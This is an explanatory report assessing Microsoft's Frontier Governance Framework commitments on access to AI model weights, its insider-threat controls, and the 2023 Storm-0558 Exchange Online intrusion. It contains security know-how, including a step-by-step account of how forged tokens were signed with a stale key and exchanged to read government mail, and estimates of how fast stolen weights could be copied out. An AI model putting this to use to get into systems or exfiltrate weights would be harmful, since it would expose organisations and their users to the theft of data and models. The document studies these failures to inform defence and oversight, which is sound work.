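# Microsoft's Security Record and Its Claims About Access to AI Models

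## The three documents and the terms needed to read them

Microsoft develops its own artificial intelligence models and runs the cloud data centres in which it trains them. It sets out its rules for the most capable of these models in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (the Framework), a fifteen-page document first published in February 2025 and revised a year later. A few lines describe who may access the models and how Microsoft protects the files that hold them. Nobody outside the company can walk in and inspect those protections.

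Outsiders need a reason to believe a company's description of controls they cannot see. This problem is common. A bank's customers cannot see the vault, and patients cannot see where a hospital keeps their records.

Several kinds of evidence help in judging Microsoft's security claims, though none is conclusive. The wording is the easiest to examine. A company commits itself to more by naming a specific control than by referring to best practice. A report by someone with the standing to question the company's engineers is stronger evidence. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, published such a report on how a Chinese espionage group had read American officials' email on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also reports on its own security programme, but it chooses what to count. Its other security failures give some idea of whether the case the panel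 examined was isolated.

Some outsiders get partial access. Auditors certify Microsoft products against standards such as ISO 27001. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have also agreed with the company to test its frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. As ITPro describes them, these tests cover what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, but not who inside Microsoft could copy it.

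### Microsoft as model developer and cloud operator

Microsoft first became prominent in the current wave of AI by backing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It funded OpenAI when OpenAI was still a young research lab, and used exclusive rights to OpenAI's models to build up its cloud business, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*. Microsoft's own large models came later. In August 2025 its Microsoft AI division began public tests of MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model (a general-purpose model on which developers build products) that the division had trained from start to finish, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model*. The division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, told Bloomberg that he wants the division to reach the state of the art by 2027 (*Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge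 AI Models By 2027*, 2026).

In June 2026 the division announced seven models. The flagship was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that Microsoft had trained it from scratch, without using the outputs of other labs' models, and that it was among the strongest models of its size. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) was less favourable, placing it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, on the published benchmarks.

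Its successor may be much stronger. On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which took 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of text and other data. MAI-Base-2 still had to go through the later adjustments that make a model usable. Suleyman nevertheless told staff that it already beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider story. He relied on private comparisons, so this is another claim that outsiders cannot check.

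A month later, the division announced another batch in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). It included MAI Code 2, for programming, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, for defending large bodies of software. Microsoft claims that the cyber model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task. If that is even roughly right, attackers would want a copy too. The division's website still offered MAI-Thinking-1 for reasoning.

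The other half of Microsoft's role is running Azure, its cloud, which consists of data centres whose computing power it rents out and uses itself. In the Framework, Microsoft bases its approach to security on operating the machines on which it trains and runs its models. This lets the company put protections at every layer, from the hardware to the finished product, without needing another company's permission. It also means that no separate cloud provider could notice when something goes wrong.

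Copies of the models may not all stay on Microsoft's own systems. Suleyman wrote in June that developers would also find the MAI models on OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, which other companies run. Exame reports that Microsoft plans to license MAI-Base-2's weights to trusted partners through Foundry, its platform for AI developers. If those partners may take the weights elsewhere, there will be more copies to guard, even though none were stolen. Microsoft also hosts other developers' models, and 凤凰网 notes that Azure customers can use OpenAI's.

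### What each document is

Microsoft traces the Framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024. Under the Framework, the company assesses its most advanced models for five dangerous abilities: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with destructive cyberattacks, doing expert work without supervision, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. Microsoft added the last two in February 2026, when it also adjusted the document to new legal requirements in the European Union, California and New York. Assessors score each model on each ability, from low to critical, before any safeguards are in place. Microsoft calls this the pre-mitigation score, and the higher it is, the more protection the model is supposed to get.

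The Cyber Safety Review Board (the Board) wrote the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The report is dated 20 March, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. Eight of the Board's twelve members were federal officials, from agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI, and four came from the private sector. The Board gathered information from 20 organisations, including Microsoft and its competitors Google and Amazon Web Services, and said Microsoft cooperated fully. Its best-known finding is that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Its remit covered the email intrusion and the login systems of cloud companies in general, but not AI models.

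The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is a company-wide security programme that outsiders know mainly through Microsoft's periodic reports. Microsoft announced SFI in November 2023, after the intrusion but five months before the Board's report, so it cannot have begun as a response to the Board's findings. Rob Joyce, who had sat on the panel for the National Security Agency, described it in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) as part of Microsoft's "broader strategic response". Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth in the series, groups the work under six "pillars" and reports that three objectives have reached their target.

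In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it intends to use alongside the Framework (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). The Code is easy to confuse with the Framework, but it sets rules for how the models themselves should behave, including that they must accept being shut down. Microsoft has not yet trained any of its current models on the Code.

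The main dates run as follows. Those up to January 2024, apart from the start of SFI, come from the Board.

- April to August 2021: Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for an espionage group with ties to the Chinese state, has access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account.
- May and June 2023: the group reads the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The US State Department notices on 15 June and tells Microsoft the next day.
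- 11 August 2023: the Secretary of Homeland Security announces the Board's review.
- November 2023: Microsoft announces SFI.
- January 2024: Microsoft discloses a separate intrusion, in which a different state-backed group got into corporate email and source code.
- 2 April 2024: the Board's report appears.
- May 2024: Microsoft signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- February 2025: first version of the Framework.
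- August 2025: public tests of MAI-1-preview begin.
- February 2026: revised Framework.
- June 2026: MAI-Thinking-1.
- July 2026: fourth SFI progress report.
- October and November 2026: Microsoft finishes pre-training MAI-Base-2, then releases MAI Code 2 and MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

The Board therefore examined Microsoft before the company had publicly shown any of its MAI models. Everything the Board learned about Microsoft's practices predates the models that the Framework now has to protect.

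### Weights, keys, tokens and logs

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. MAI-Base-2 has about 2.8 trillion of them, and for practical purposes they are the model. People who use Microsoft's Copilot assistant send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights. Someone who copies the weights, however, can use them to run a competing service. Copying leaves the original in place, so Microsoft may not notice the theft for a long time.

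After a user logs in, a login system issues a signed authentication token, which other services accept so that the user need not enter a password again. The system signs these tokens with a signing key, which works like the stamp in a registry office. Clerks elsewhere accept a certificate because it bears the stamp, without asking the office whether it issued the certificate. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make as many tokens as they like.

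A token works like a wristband at a swimming pool, where the attendant checks the band and not the face. A stolen token lets a thief in as one person, but a signing key is like the machine that makes the wristbands, so a thief who has it can get in as anyone. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 captured an engineer's token in 2021 and used it to get into the corporate network. In 2023 the group had a signing key and used it to forge tokens for the mailboxes it chose.

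An access control list sets out who may open what. A nursery's list of the adults who may collect each child works the same way. It has to be kept up to date, because last year's childminder can still collect the child until somebody removes the name. In the Framework, Microsoft promises access control list "hygiene", by which security engineers usually mean this kind of upkeep.

An audit log records who opened what and when. It does not stop an intrusion, but someone who reads it can discover one afterwards. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because its staff had set up alerts on a log of mailbox access, which at the time Microsoft gave only to customers who paid for a premium service.

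Encryption at rest means scrambling data while it sits in storage. It protects model weights well against someone who steals a disk, but poorly against someone whose job includes running the model. A computer ordinarily has to unscramble the weights before the model can answer a question, and someone with access to the computer at that point may be able to read them.

A two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. For example, many clubs require two signatures on a cheque so that the treasurer cannot empty the account without help. The rule fails when the two signers collude or, probably more often, when the second signs whatever the treasurer presents without checking it.

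### Three kinds of insider

Microsoft says in the Framework that its stronger protections cover "insider threats", but it does not distinguish between types of insider. The phrase can refer to at least three kinds of people.

A malicious insider is an employee or contractor who deliberately misuses their access, such as a researcher who copies a model's weights to sell them. A careless insider causes harm without meaning to, for example by putting the weights on a personal drive to work on them at home. A compromised account is one that an outsider has taken over, possibly without the employee having done anything, so that the outsider looks like a member of staff to every system.

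The 2021 intrusion was of this last sort. Microsoft had bought the networking company Affirmed Networks the year before, and it believes that Storm-0558 had already broken into an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which let the group in. The Board's report contains much less about malicious insiders. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the signing key. One was that an insider had stolen it while Microsoft was creating it, and another involved a quantum computer. Nine months after the discovery, the company told the Board that it was still investigating, so insider theft remained only a possibility.

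The distinction matters because the controls do not work equally well in all three cases. Stricter login checks can stop a stranger with a stolen token, but not a researcher who wants to sell the weights and logs in with their own account. Giving fewer people access helps in all three cases, since it leaves fewer people to corrupt, fewer to make mistakes and fewer accounts to take over. An audit log will record the theft if it covers the right systems, but investigators may not be able to tell at first whether the thief was the employee or an intruder using the employee's account, because both appear under the same name. They then have to check which device made the copy, where and when, and ask the employee.

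## What Microsoft's framework says about access to models and weights

Microsoft's rules on who may access the weights, and how it guards them, take up about one of the Framework's fifteen pages. Microsoft calls the security of frontier models the Framework's "first priority". It requires nearly all the stronger protections only when its own assessors give a model a high score for danger, so this section explains the scoring first.

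### How a model reaches a security tier

Under the February 2026 text, Microsoft first decides which models to test. It tests any model covered by the frontier rules of a law such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. It also tests any model it has substantially fine-tuned, meaning trained further with more than a third of the computing power used for the original.

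The tests at this stage are ordinary benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Microsoft calls the results "leading indicators". It assumes that a model which reasons poorly won't be much help to a weapons builder, so general tests that take little effort to run can screen out most models. Microsoft only uses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because assessors learn nothing from a test that every model passes. It runs them during pre-training, after pre-training, after the later adjustments and before release, and repeats them at least every six months.

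Microsoft says every model subject to these tests gets "robust baseline security protection". It doesn't say what the baseline contains, so an outsider can't tell whether it is strict or lax.

If the benchmarks reveal "frontier capabilities", Microsoft carries out a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it for the task or connecting it to useful tools. A footnote in the 2025 version defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. Read strictly, this odd definition exempted any model that had only caught up with the best competitor, however dangerous the competitor's model was. The 2026 revision dropped the footnote without replacing it, so whether a model moves beyond the baseline now depends on a term that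 Microsoft no longer explains.

The deeper assessment ends by giving each ability a pre-mitigation score, and one high score is enough to move the model up a tier. For cyberattacks, a high score means the model meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example by discovering chains of unknown software flaws. For autonomy, it means the model can do several days' worth of general work on its own and correct complex errors along the way, or can complete the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.

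Scoring what a model can do before safeguards are added is the right way to judge the risk from theft. Microsoft can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, but a thief who has the weights can run them without the filters and try to train the refusals away.

However, Microsoft also lets its assessors consider "potential system-level mitigations" when they decide on the level, along with how much the model adds to tools that people can already get, including models with published weights. Considering existing tools is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing something that is freely available elsewhere. Considering system-level mitigations is harder to defend. Safeguards such as filters are not copied along with the weights, yet they could lead Microsoft to give a model weaker protection against theft. Microsoft may never use its discretion in this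 way, but nothing in the text prevents it.

Microsoft has also published thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but not for the two newer abilities, loss of control and manipulation. It says it is still researching how to evaluate them. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft says it updated the Framework to address loss of control. The Framework now lists that risk, but without a threshold there is no published standard for when it would call for stronger protection of a model.

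The extra security measures for high and critical models are required only before deployment, although the weights exist from early in training. A finished model could stay on Microsoft's servers under only baseline security while assessors work on it or staff use it internally. Because the benchmarks begin during pre-training, Microsoft could tighten security much sooner, and a sensible security team would, but Microsoft has set itself no deadline for doing so.

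### The high tier

For a model that scores high, Microsoft promises security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It is unclear whether "most" also applies to insider threats. If it doesn't, Microsoft is promising to stop every insider, which no company could do. The framework then lists three "examples of requirements", so the full list may be longer.

Restricted access is the example that bears most directly on insiders. Microsoft says it limits access to the weights of its most capable models "other than for core research and for safety and security teams". As worded, the limit doesn't apply to those teams, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people are in them.

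The number of people the exception covers depends on what "safety and security teams" means. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers filed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a threat intelligence community of more than 10,000 security researchers, analysts and threat hunters. It also describes a responsible AI community of more than 540 employees, over half of them full-time. On the widest reading, the exception covers more than 10,000 people, not counting the researchers it also covers. On a narrow reading, it covers the few dozen who test and guard one model. Microsoft surely doesn't intend the widest reading, but the framework would need one more sentence to rule it out.

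Microsoft doesn't say whether "access" means downloading the weights file or starting a program that loads the weights without showing them to the person who started it. The second is much safer, and a company could let hundreds of researchers do it while allowing only a handful to download the file.

The exception also leaves out the engineers who keep a model running for customers. They would seem to need access, but they belong to none of the named teams. Perhaps Microsoft has arranged for them never to handle the weights directly, or perhaps the list is a summary and was not meant as a complete rule.

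The next example is "defense in depth", which means using several layers of controls so that one can fail without exposing the weights. Microsoft also says that it encrypts model weights, but not whether it does so in storage, on the network or while a computer is using them. Only encryption during use would do much to protect the weights from staff who run the model.

The last example is security red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to steal the weights. Microsoft will use third parties for this "where appropriate", so it could use an internal red team every time and still satisfy the wording. For tests of a model's capabilities, Microsoft says that internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to involve outsiders. It doesn't say who decides this for tests of weight security.

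### The critical tier

Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" for a model that scores critical, but concedes that security practices still have to mature before they can protect such a model. This makes the tier more a plan than a set of controls. The requirements "will likely include" hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world.

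The bandwidth limit is the one measure on the page that would work against almost any thief, including a trusted insider. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical paper on the division's reasoning model, the underlying model has 962 billion parameters. At one byte each, the file is a little under a terabyte. A thief with an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could copy it out in about two hours. If the cables leaving the secure area carried only ten megabits per second, copying it would take almost nine days, which might give someone time to notice. The model could still answer questions over those cables, because text uses very little bandwidth.

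Most of these measures would also be useful for models that aren't critical. Logging is inexpensive and routine, so it is strange that the framework mentions it only as something Microsoft will probably require at the top tier.

### Where the tiers fall on RAND's scale

The phrase about cybercrime groups and insider threats has a likely source. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Microsoft lists among its best-practice references. RAND ranks protection by the strongest attacker that it should probably stop:

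- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who take opportunities as they find them and don't invest much in any one target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly the intelligence services of major states.
- SL5: the operations to which the most capable of those institutions give top priority.

Microsoft's high tier matches RAND's SL3 almost word for word, except for "most". RAND recommends layers of controls that provide redundancy if some fail, and advanced red teaming by third parties that reasonably simulates relevant attackers. Microsoft's examples of measures use nearly the same language, but Microsoft adds "where appropriate" after mentioning third parties. The bandwidth limit in Microsoft's critical tier also appears in RAND's report, among the measures against the strongest attackers.

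Microsoft's examples leave out some of RAND's other advice, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and using confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor while it is in use. Readers would learn more about protection from staff if Microsoft included either measure than they do from the sentence on encryption.

In the 2026 revision, Microsoft added that it uses the RAND scale "as a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" for unreleased weights and critical infrastructure. It doesn't name a level, so readers learn very little about its own security. The high tier's wording suggests SL3, but that is an inference, and Microsoft hasn't claimed to have reached SL3 for any model.

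If the inference is right, Microsoft has not promised that its safeguards for high-risk models would stop state attackers. RAND places state operations at SL4 and SL5, which would cover a group like Storm-0558. Only the critical tier's safeguards might stop such a group, and Microsoft hasn't finished designing them.

### Other promises about weights, from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft made its first public promise on this subject at the White House in July 2023, when it and six other AI companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. This access rule is better than the Framework's because it applies to each person, whereas the Framework exempts whole teams, and because it also covers models that haven't received a high score.

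That October, in its response to the British government before the AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) gave more detail. It said that it encrypted weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", monitored its AI environments for internal and external threats, and applied stricter controls to highly capable models. It also said that it logs and retains access requests and analyses them for anomalies. These are requests to enter data centres, since the sentence follows a passage on that subject and its footnote leads to a page on physical security. Such logs would not record a researcher copying the weights remotely.

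The first version of the Framework came in February 2025. Its security tiers are almost word for word those of 2026, and Microsoft even printed the same paragraph on full-stack security twice. The revision a year later removed the repetition and changed little else on the page. Most of the real changes are elsewhere:

- In 2025 Microsoft tested any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In 2026 it tied the tests to the scope of the laws, so a team's ambitions no longer bring a model in.
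- In 2025 it promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. In 2026 it promised to repeat it after a material change to the deployed model's risk profile.
- In 2025 it said that it would consider improvements to the Framework every six months. That became at least every twelve.
- In 2025 it would publish updates at once "where appropriate". It now has to publish any material revision within 30 days.

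The last change makes Microsoft easier to hold to account. The first three loosen its obligations, though Microsoft explains them as alignment with regulation and industry standards, and the laws impose duties of their own. Less frequent scoring also matters for security, because the scores determine how well Microsoft must guard the weights. A model can gain abilities through new tools or techniques that nobody at Microsoft counts as a material change. The revision kept the six-monthly benchmarks, which reduce that risk.

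The most informative statement is the OECD report of April 2025, two months after the first Framework. In it Microsoft repeats much of the British response, but drops "where applicable" from the sentence on encryption. Microsoft says it follows least privilege, under which each account gets only the access its owner's work requires. It also says it uses just-in-time access, under which staff receive access when they need it and lose it afterwards, so a thief who takes over an account between those periods does not get that access. Microsoft also names a dedicated Insider Threat Team, and says all its red team operations assume insider access, meaning the testers start from inside the company.

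Neither version of the Framework uses any of those terms, though Microsoft had them available in 2025 and could have added them in 2026. The omission may be deliberate, because the new laws apply to the Framework and a company has reason to keep its wording loose in a document that regulators will hold it to. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as different people writing the two documents.

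The OECD report also makes the high tier look less substantial. If Microsoft already encrypts all its weights, the high tier's sentence on encryption adds nothing to the baseline. That leaves red teaming and the restriction of access to certain teams, and least privilege should already provide most of that restriction.

In 2026 Microsoft also rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for all its AI products. Models that score low or medium under the Framework fall under the wider programme that the Standard governs. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version sets separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. The web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that it separates the duties of developers from those of deployers, incorporates policies that used to be separate, and follows the company's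 Security Development Lifecycle (its mandatory process for building secure software) more closely. Access rules for weights could be in any of those places, but the summary doesn't mention them.

### What is missing from the Framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Microsoft among the eleven whose policies cover the security of weights, but doesn't grade how much each company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Because those scores assess written policies, even a full score wouldn't show how secure a company's servers are.

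For access by Microsoft's own staff, the most useful additions would be specific and fairly dull.

The obvious figure for Microsoft to publish is the number of people who can copy the weights of its best model. If Microsoft reported 40, for example, outsiders could compare that with other developers' figures and ask about any later rise, say to 400. The number alone would be of little help to an attacker.

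The Framework has no two-person rule at any tier, including critical. The closest measure in Microsoft's other statements covers its AI Red Team, which keeps test results in an environment that requires a custom access request for every operation. Microsoft doesn't say that a second person must approve the request, or that weights get the same treatment. An authorised researcher acting alone could copy the weights without breaking any rule in the Framework.

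For models below the critical tier, Microsoft does not promise to log what staff do with the weights. It almost certainly keeps some logs, since it claims to monitor for internal threats and can hardly do that without records. But a general monitoring system may record that an employee logged in without recording which files she opened.

Microsoft also does not say how long it keeps such records. Storm-0558 was in the corporate network about two years before anyone noticed the theft of mail, and investigators can reconstruct an intrusion like that only from logs that go back that far. The theft of model weights could go unnoticed even longer, because the thief may use them quietly.

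Microsoft publishes no results of its attempts to steal its own weights, and its Framework doesn't commit it to publishing them. It has a decent reason not to publish a full report, which would help attackers. But it could still publish how many exercises it ran in a year, whether outsiders took part and whether anyone got to the weights. A statement like "Our testers reached the weights twice and we closed both routes" would be more reassuring than silence, at least to readers who know how red teaming usually goes.

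The Framework covers the models that Microsoft develops, and other companies' models only when Microsoft fine-tunes them substantially. OpenAI's models on Azure otherwise fall outside its tiers, although a Microsoft insider might find them just as tempting. Another gap is that Microsoft sets no conditions in the security passage for partners who license its weights. Microsoft says only that it will tailor security to the way it makes each model available.

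### Approval, audit and the pause clause

After the assessment, staff send the documentation and a recommendation on release to the executive officers who run Microsoft's AI governance programme. The recommendation must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be released securely. The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether the people who prepared the case made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which is a sensible check on staff who want to release it.

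Microsoft doesn't name the officers, and each of them may delegate the decision. More importantly, they approve the release of a model, but the Framework assigns nobody to approve who gets access to its weights. That question comes up long before release and keeps coming up as staff change jobs.

The Framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors, unlike outsiders, could compare the access list with the staff who still need access and look for accounts that should have been removed. They work for Microsoft, but in a well-run company they report to someone above the managers whose work they inspect. Microsoft doesn't say whether its auditors have ever examined access to weights. In the OECD report, Microsoft describes a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly under its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. It also describes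 regular reports to a committee of the board, but these cover all of responsible AI, so the committee may not spend long on access to weights.

Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. This may be more useful than the audit, because if 300 people can download a model, the person who notices is likely to be one of them.

In the strongest sentence of the Framework, Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods can address that risk. This time it does not add the qualifier "where appropriate." METR found conditions for pausing development in eight of the twelve policies.

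The clause should matter most at the critical tier. Microsoft admits that the security practices for that tier need more work, so if a model scored critical before that work was done, Microsoft ought to pause training. This assumes that theft counts as a risk under the clause, which it probably does, since the same paragraph mentions security mitigations. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and in the Framework it doesn't promise to tell anyone that it has paused.

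Pausing also does less against theft than against misuse. Customers can't misuse a model that Microsoft withholds, but the weights of a half-trained or unreleased model are still on the servers, and a thief can take them during the pause as well as before it. Stopping training only keeps the model from becoming more valuable.

In the clause before this one, Microsoft confuses the two kinds of safeguard in the same way. After applying safety and security measures, it re-tests the model to make sure that its capabilities now rate low or medium. This test can show that the model refuses dangerous requests, but not that the access controls work, because they don't change what the model can do. Microsoft checks those controls only through red teaming, for which it sets no pass mark.

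### Whether any Microsoft model has scored high

Every measure in the high tier applies only if a model scores high. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details, so readers should be able to look up whether a model scored high.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, a short public data sheet, states that the model accepts text and has a training cut-off of July 2025, but it gives no risk level for any of the five abilities. Under safety, it refers readers to the technical paper. That paper has sections on internal safety evaluation and on red teaming by Microsoft's own staff and by independent testers, but none of its headings names the Framework or its scores.

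One innocent reason may be that the model was too small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion of its parameters at a time and that the base model read 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. The EU's frontier rules presume that a model is covered at 10^25, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The estimate leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which could have pushed the total past the EU threshold. If it didn't, the model may have been outside the Framework, in which case Microsoft would have had no score to publish and the Framework would not have guaranteed the model even the baseline.

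The 2025 version might have covered the model, because Microsoft was by then also testing models that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities. It is unclear whether a model that Microsoft calls among the strongest of its size would have qualified.

MAI-Thinking-1's performance doesn't clearly point to a high score either. It solved 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks. That is a good result for its size, but well short of completing "the vast majority" of coding tasks at expert level, which is one of the two ways to score high on autonomy. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model could do several days of general work alone.

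The newer models are more likely candidates. On the training figures already given, MAI-Base-2 would exceed the European threshold for operations even if the chips ran at a quarter of their rated speed. MAI Cyber 2 Flash is the most interesting case, because finding flaws to repair them takes much the same skill as finding them to break in. If Microsoft scored it high for cyberattacks, the company has already had to apply its stronger protections. If neither model scored high, Microsoft can comply fully with the Framework while protecting both with baseline measures it has never described.

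## How the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion worked

Outsiders know much more about how Microsoft protected one signing key than about how it protects its model weights, because an espionage group obtained the key and used it for weeks. Most of what the Cyber Safety Review Board learned about Microsoft's internal systems came from Microsoft's briefings and written answers.

### The key that should have retired

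Microsoft runs one login system for consumers with personal accounts, such as Hotmail users, and another, Entra (formerly Azure Active Directory), for companies and government departments. Each has its own signing keys, and a consumer key should never be valid for a government employee's login.

Microsoft designed the consumer system more than 20 years ago. In 2016, it created the key that Storm-0558 later used, and it planned to retire that key in March 2021.

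Companies replace signing keys at intervals, a practice called rotation, because someone may have copied the old key. A signing key has a private half, which the login system uses to sign tokens, and a public half, which it publishes so that other services can check the signatures. To rotate, the company starts signing with a new key, waits for the old tokens to expire, and then removes the old public half from the list that services trust. Until it is removed, anyone who has the old private half can still sign tokens that those services will accept.

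By the time of the intrusion, Microsoft had automated key rotation in its enterprise system. It intended to move the consumer system to the same technology but had not done so. Staff rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when Microsoft stopped rotating them altogether after a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual process.

Stopping manual rotation was defensible as a stopgap, because removing a key too early can lock out many people and the manual process had just helped to cause an outage. But Microsoft did not replace it with automatic rotation for these keys, and it had no alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active ones were. The Board also says that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems delayed the 2016 key's removal.

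Two years after the key's planned retirement date, Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft called the key "inactive" in *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), presumably because its own systems no longer signed tokens with it, but a thief could still use it to forge tokens that worked.

In the Board's view, the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished the migration or set up an alert for ageing keys. This slightly overstates the value of an alert, which only helps if somebody acts on it, because Microsoft already knew that it had stopped rotating keys. Still, a monthly reminder that a seven-year-old key remained in service would have taken almost no effort and made the decision to stop rotation harder to forget.

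### Why a consumer key opened government mailboxes

The old key should have given the group access only to consumer mailboxes. It also worked on government mail because of a software flaw, which Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces to September 2018.

Customers wanted applications that worked with both personal and work accounts, so Microsoft began publishing the public keys used to verify tokens for both account types in one place. A service that receives a token must check that the signature is genuine and that the signer is authorized to vouch for the user. When each login system has its own list of keys, verifying the signature with a key from the right list confirms both. With a shared list, the service must separately check that the signer is authorized, which is called scope validation.

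Microsoft updated its documentation to explain the need to check scope. Its code libraries checked signatures, but the company didn't update them to check scope. In 2022 Microsoft moved its mail systems to the common list of keys. The mail developers assumed that the libraries made all the necessary checks, so they didn't add a scope check.

The flaw was like that of a clerk who accepts a birth certificate if its stamp appears in a book of valid official stamps. The book used to contain only the birth registry's stamps, but someone added the dog licensing office's stamps to save printing two books. The clerk still checks only that the stamp is in the book, so anyone who has stolen the dog licensing stamp can forge birth certificates that the clerk will accept.

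This is a common kind of bug. Each team did something reasonable, assuming another team had done the rest. The Board notes that Microsoft's partners used the same development kits, so applications outside Microsoft could have had the same weakness.

If the mail system moved to the common list only in 2022, the key could not have opened enterprise mail by this route before then, so Storm-0558 could have stolen the key years earlier, when it was of little use against governments. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that a consumer key worked on enterprise accounts. It suspects the group did so by trial and error, and believes the group studied Microsoft's technology and used test accounts to work out how to get round its security measures.

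### One forged token, from signature to mailbox

With Microsoft's technical analysis and the Board's report, a reader can trace a single forged token, for example one targeting a State Department official.

1. **Forging.** On its own computer, the group writes a token that names the official as the logged-in user and signs it with the private half of the 2016 key. It needs no password, and a second login step such as a phone code makes no difference because nobody is logging in. Microsoft has no means of stopping this step, which happens entirely outside its systems.
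2. **Presenting.** The group submits the token to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Outlook. The software finds the 2016 key on the common list, confirms the signature and accepts the token. A check should have stopped it here. The key should have left the list in 2021, and the software should have rejected a consumer key for a work account.
3. **Exchanging.** Outlook Web Access has an interface that issues a further token for Exchange Online, the mail service itself. Because of another design flaw, the interface also accepted tokens that it had issued earlier and gave out new ones in return. The group could therefore renew its access without forging anything again. The interface should have accepted only tokens that came from one of the two login systems.
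4. **Reading.** The group's scripts use the new token to download messages, attachments and whole conversations. They route the traffic through proxy servers, some of them near the target, probably so that it blends in with legitimate use.
5. **Leaving a trace.** Exchange Online records the access in a log called MailItemsAccessed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later re-enacted the downloads and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating these entries.

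Microsoft could also have caught the forgery at the second step by keeping a record of every token it issued and rejecting any that were not on it. The Board calls tokens that work this way "stateful". This check is more powerful than the others because it doesn't depend on the key's age or type. It would have protected consumer mailboxes too, and worked against a thief with a new enterprise key. The Board acknowledges that a cloud company can't apply this check to outside services that rely on its login system.

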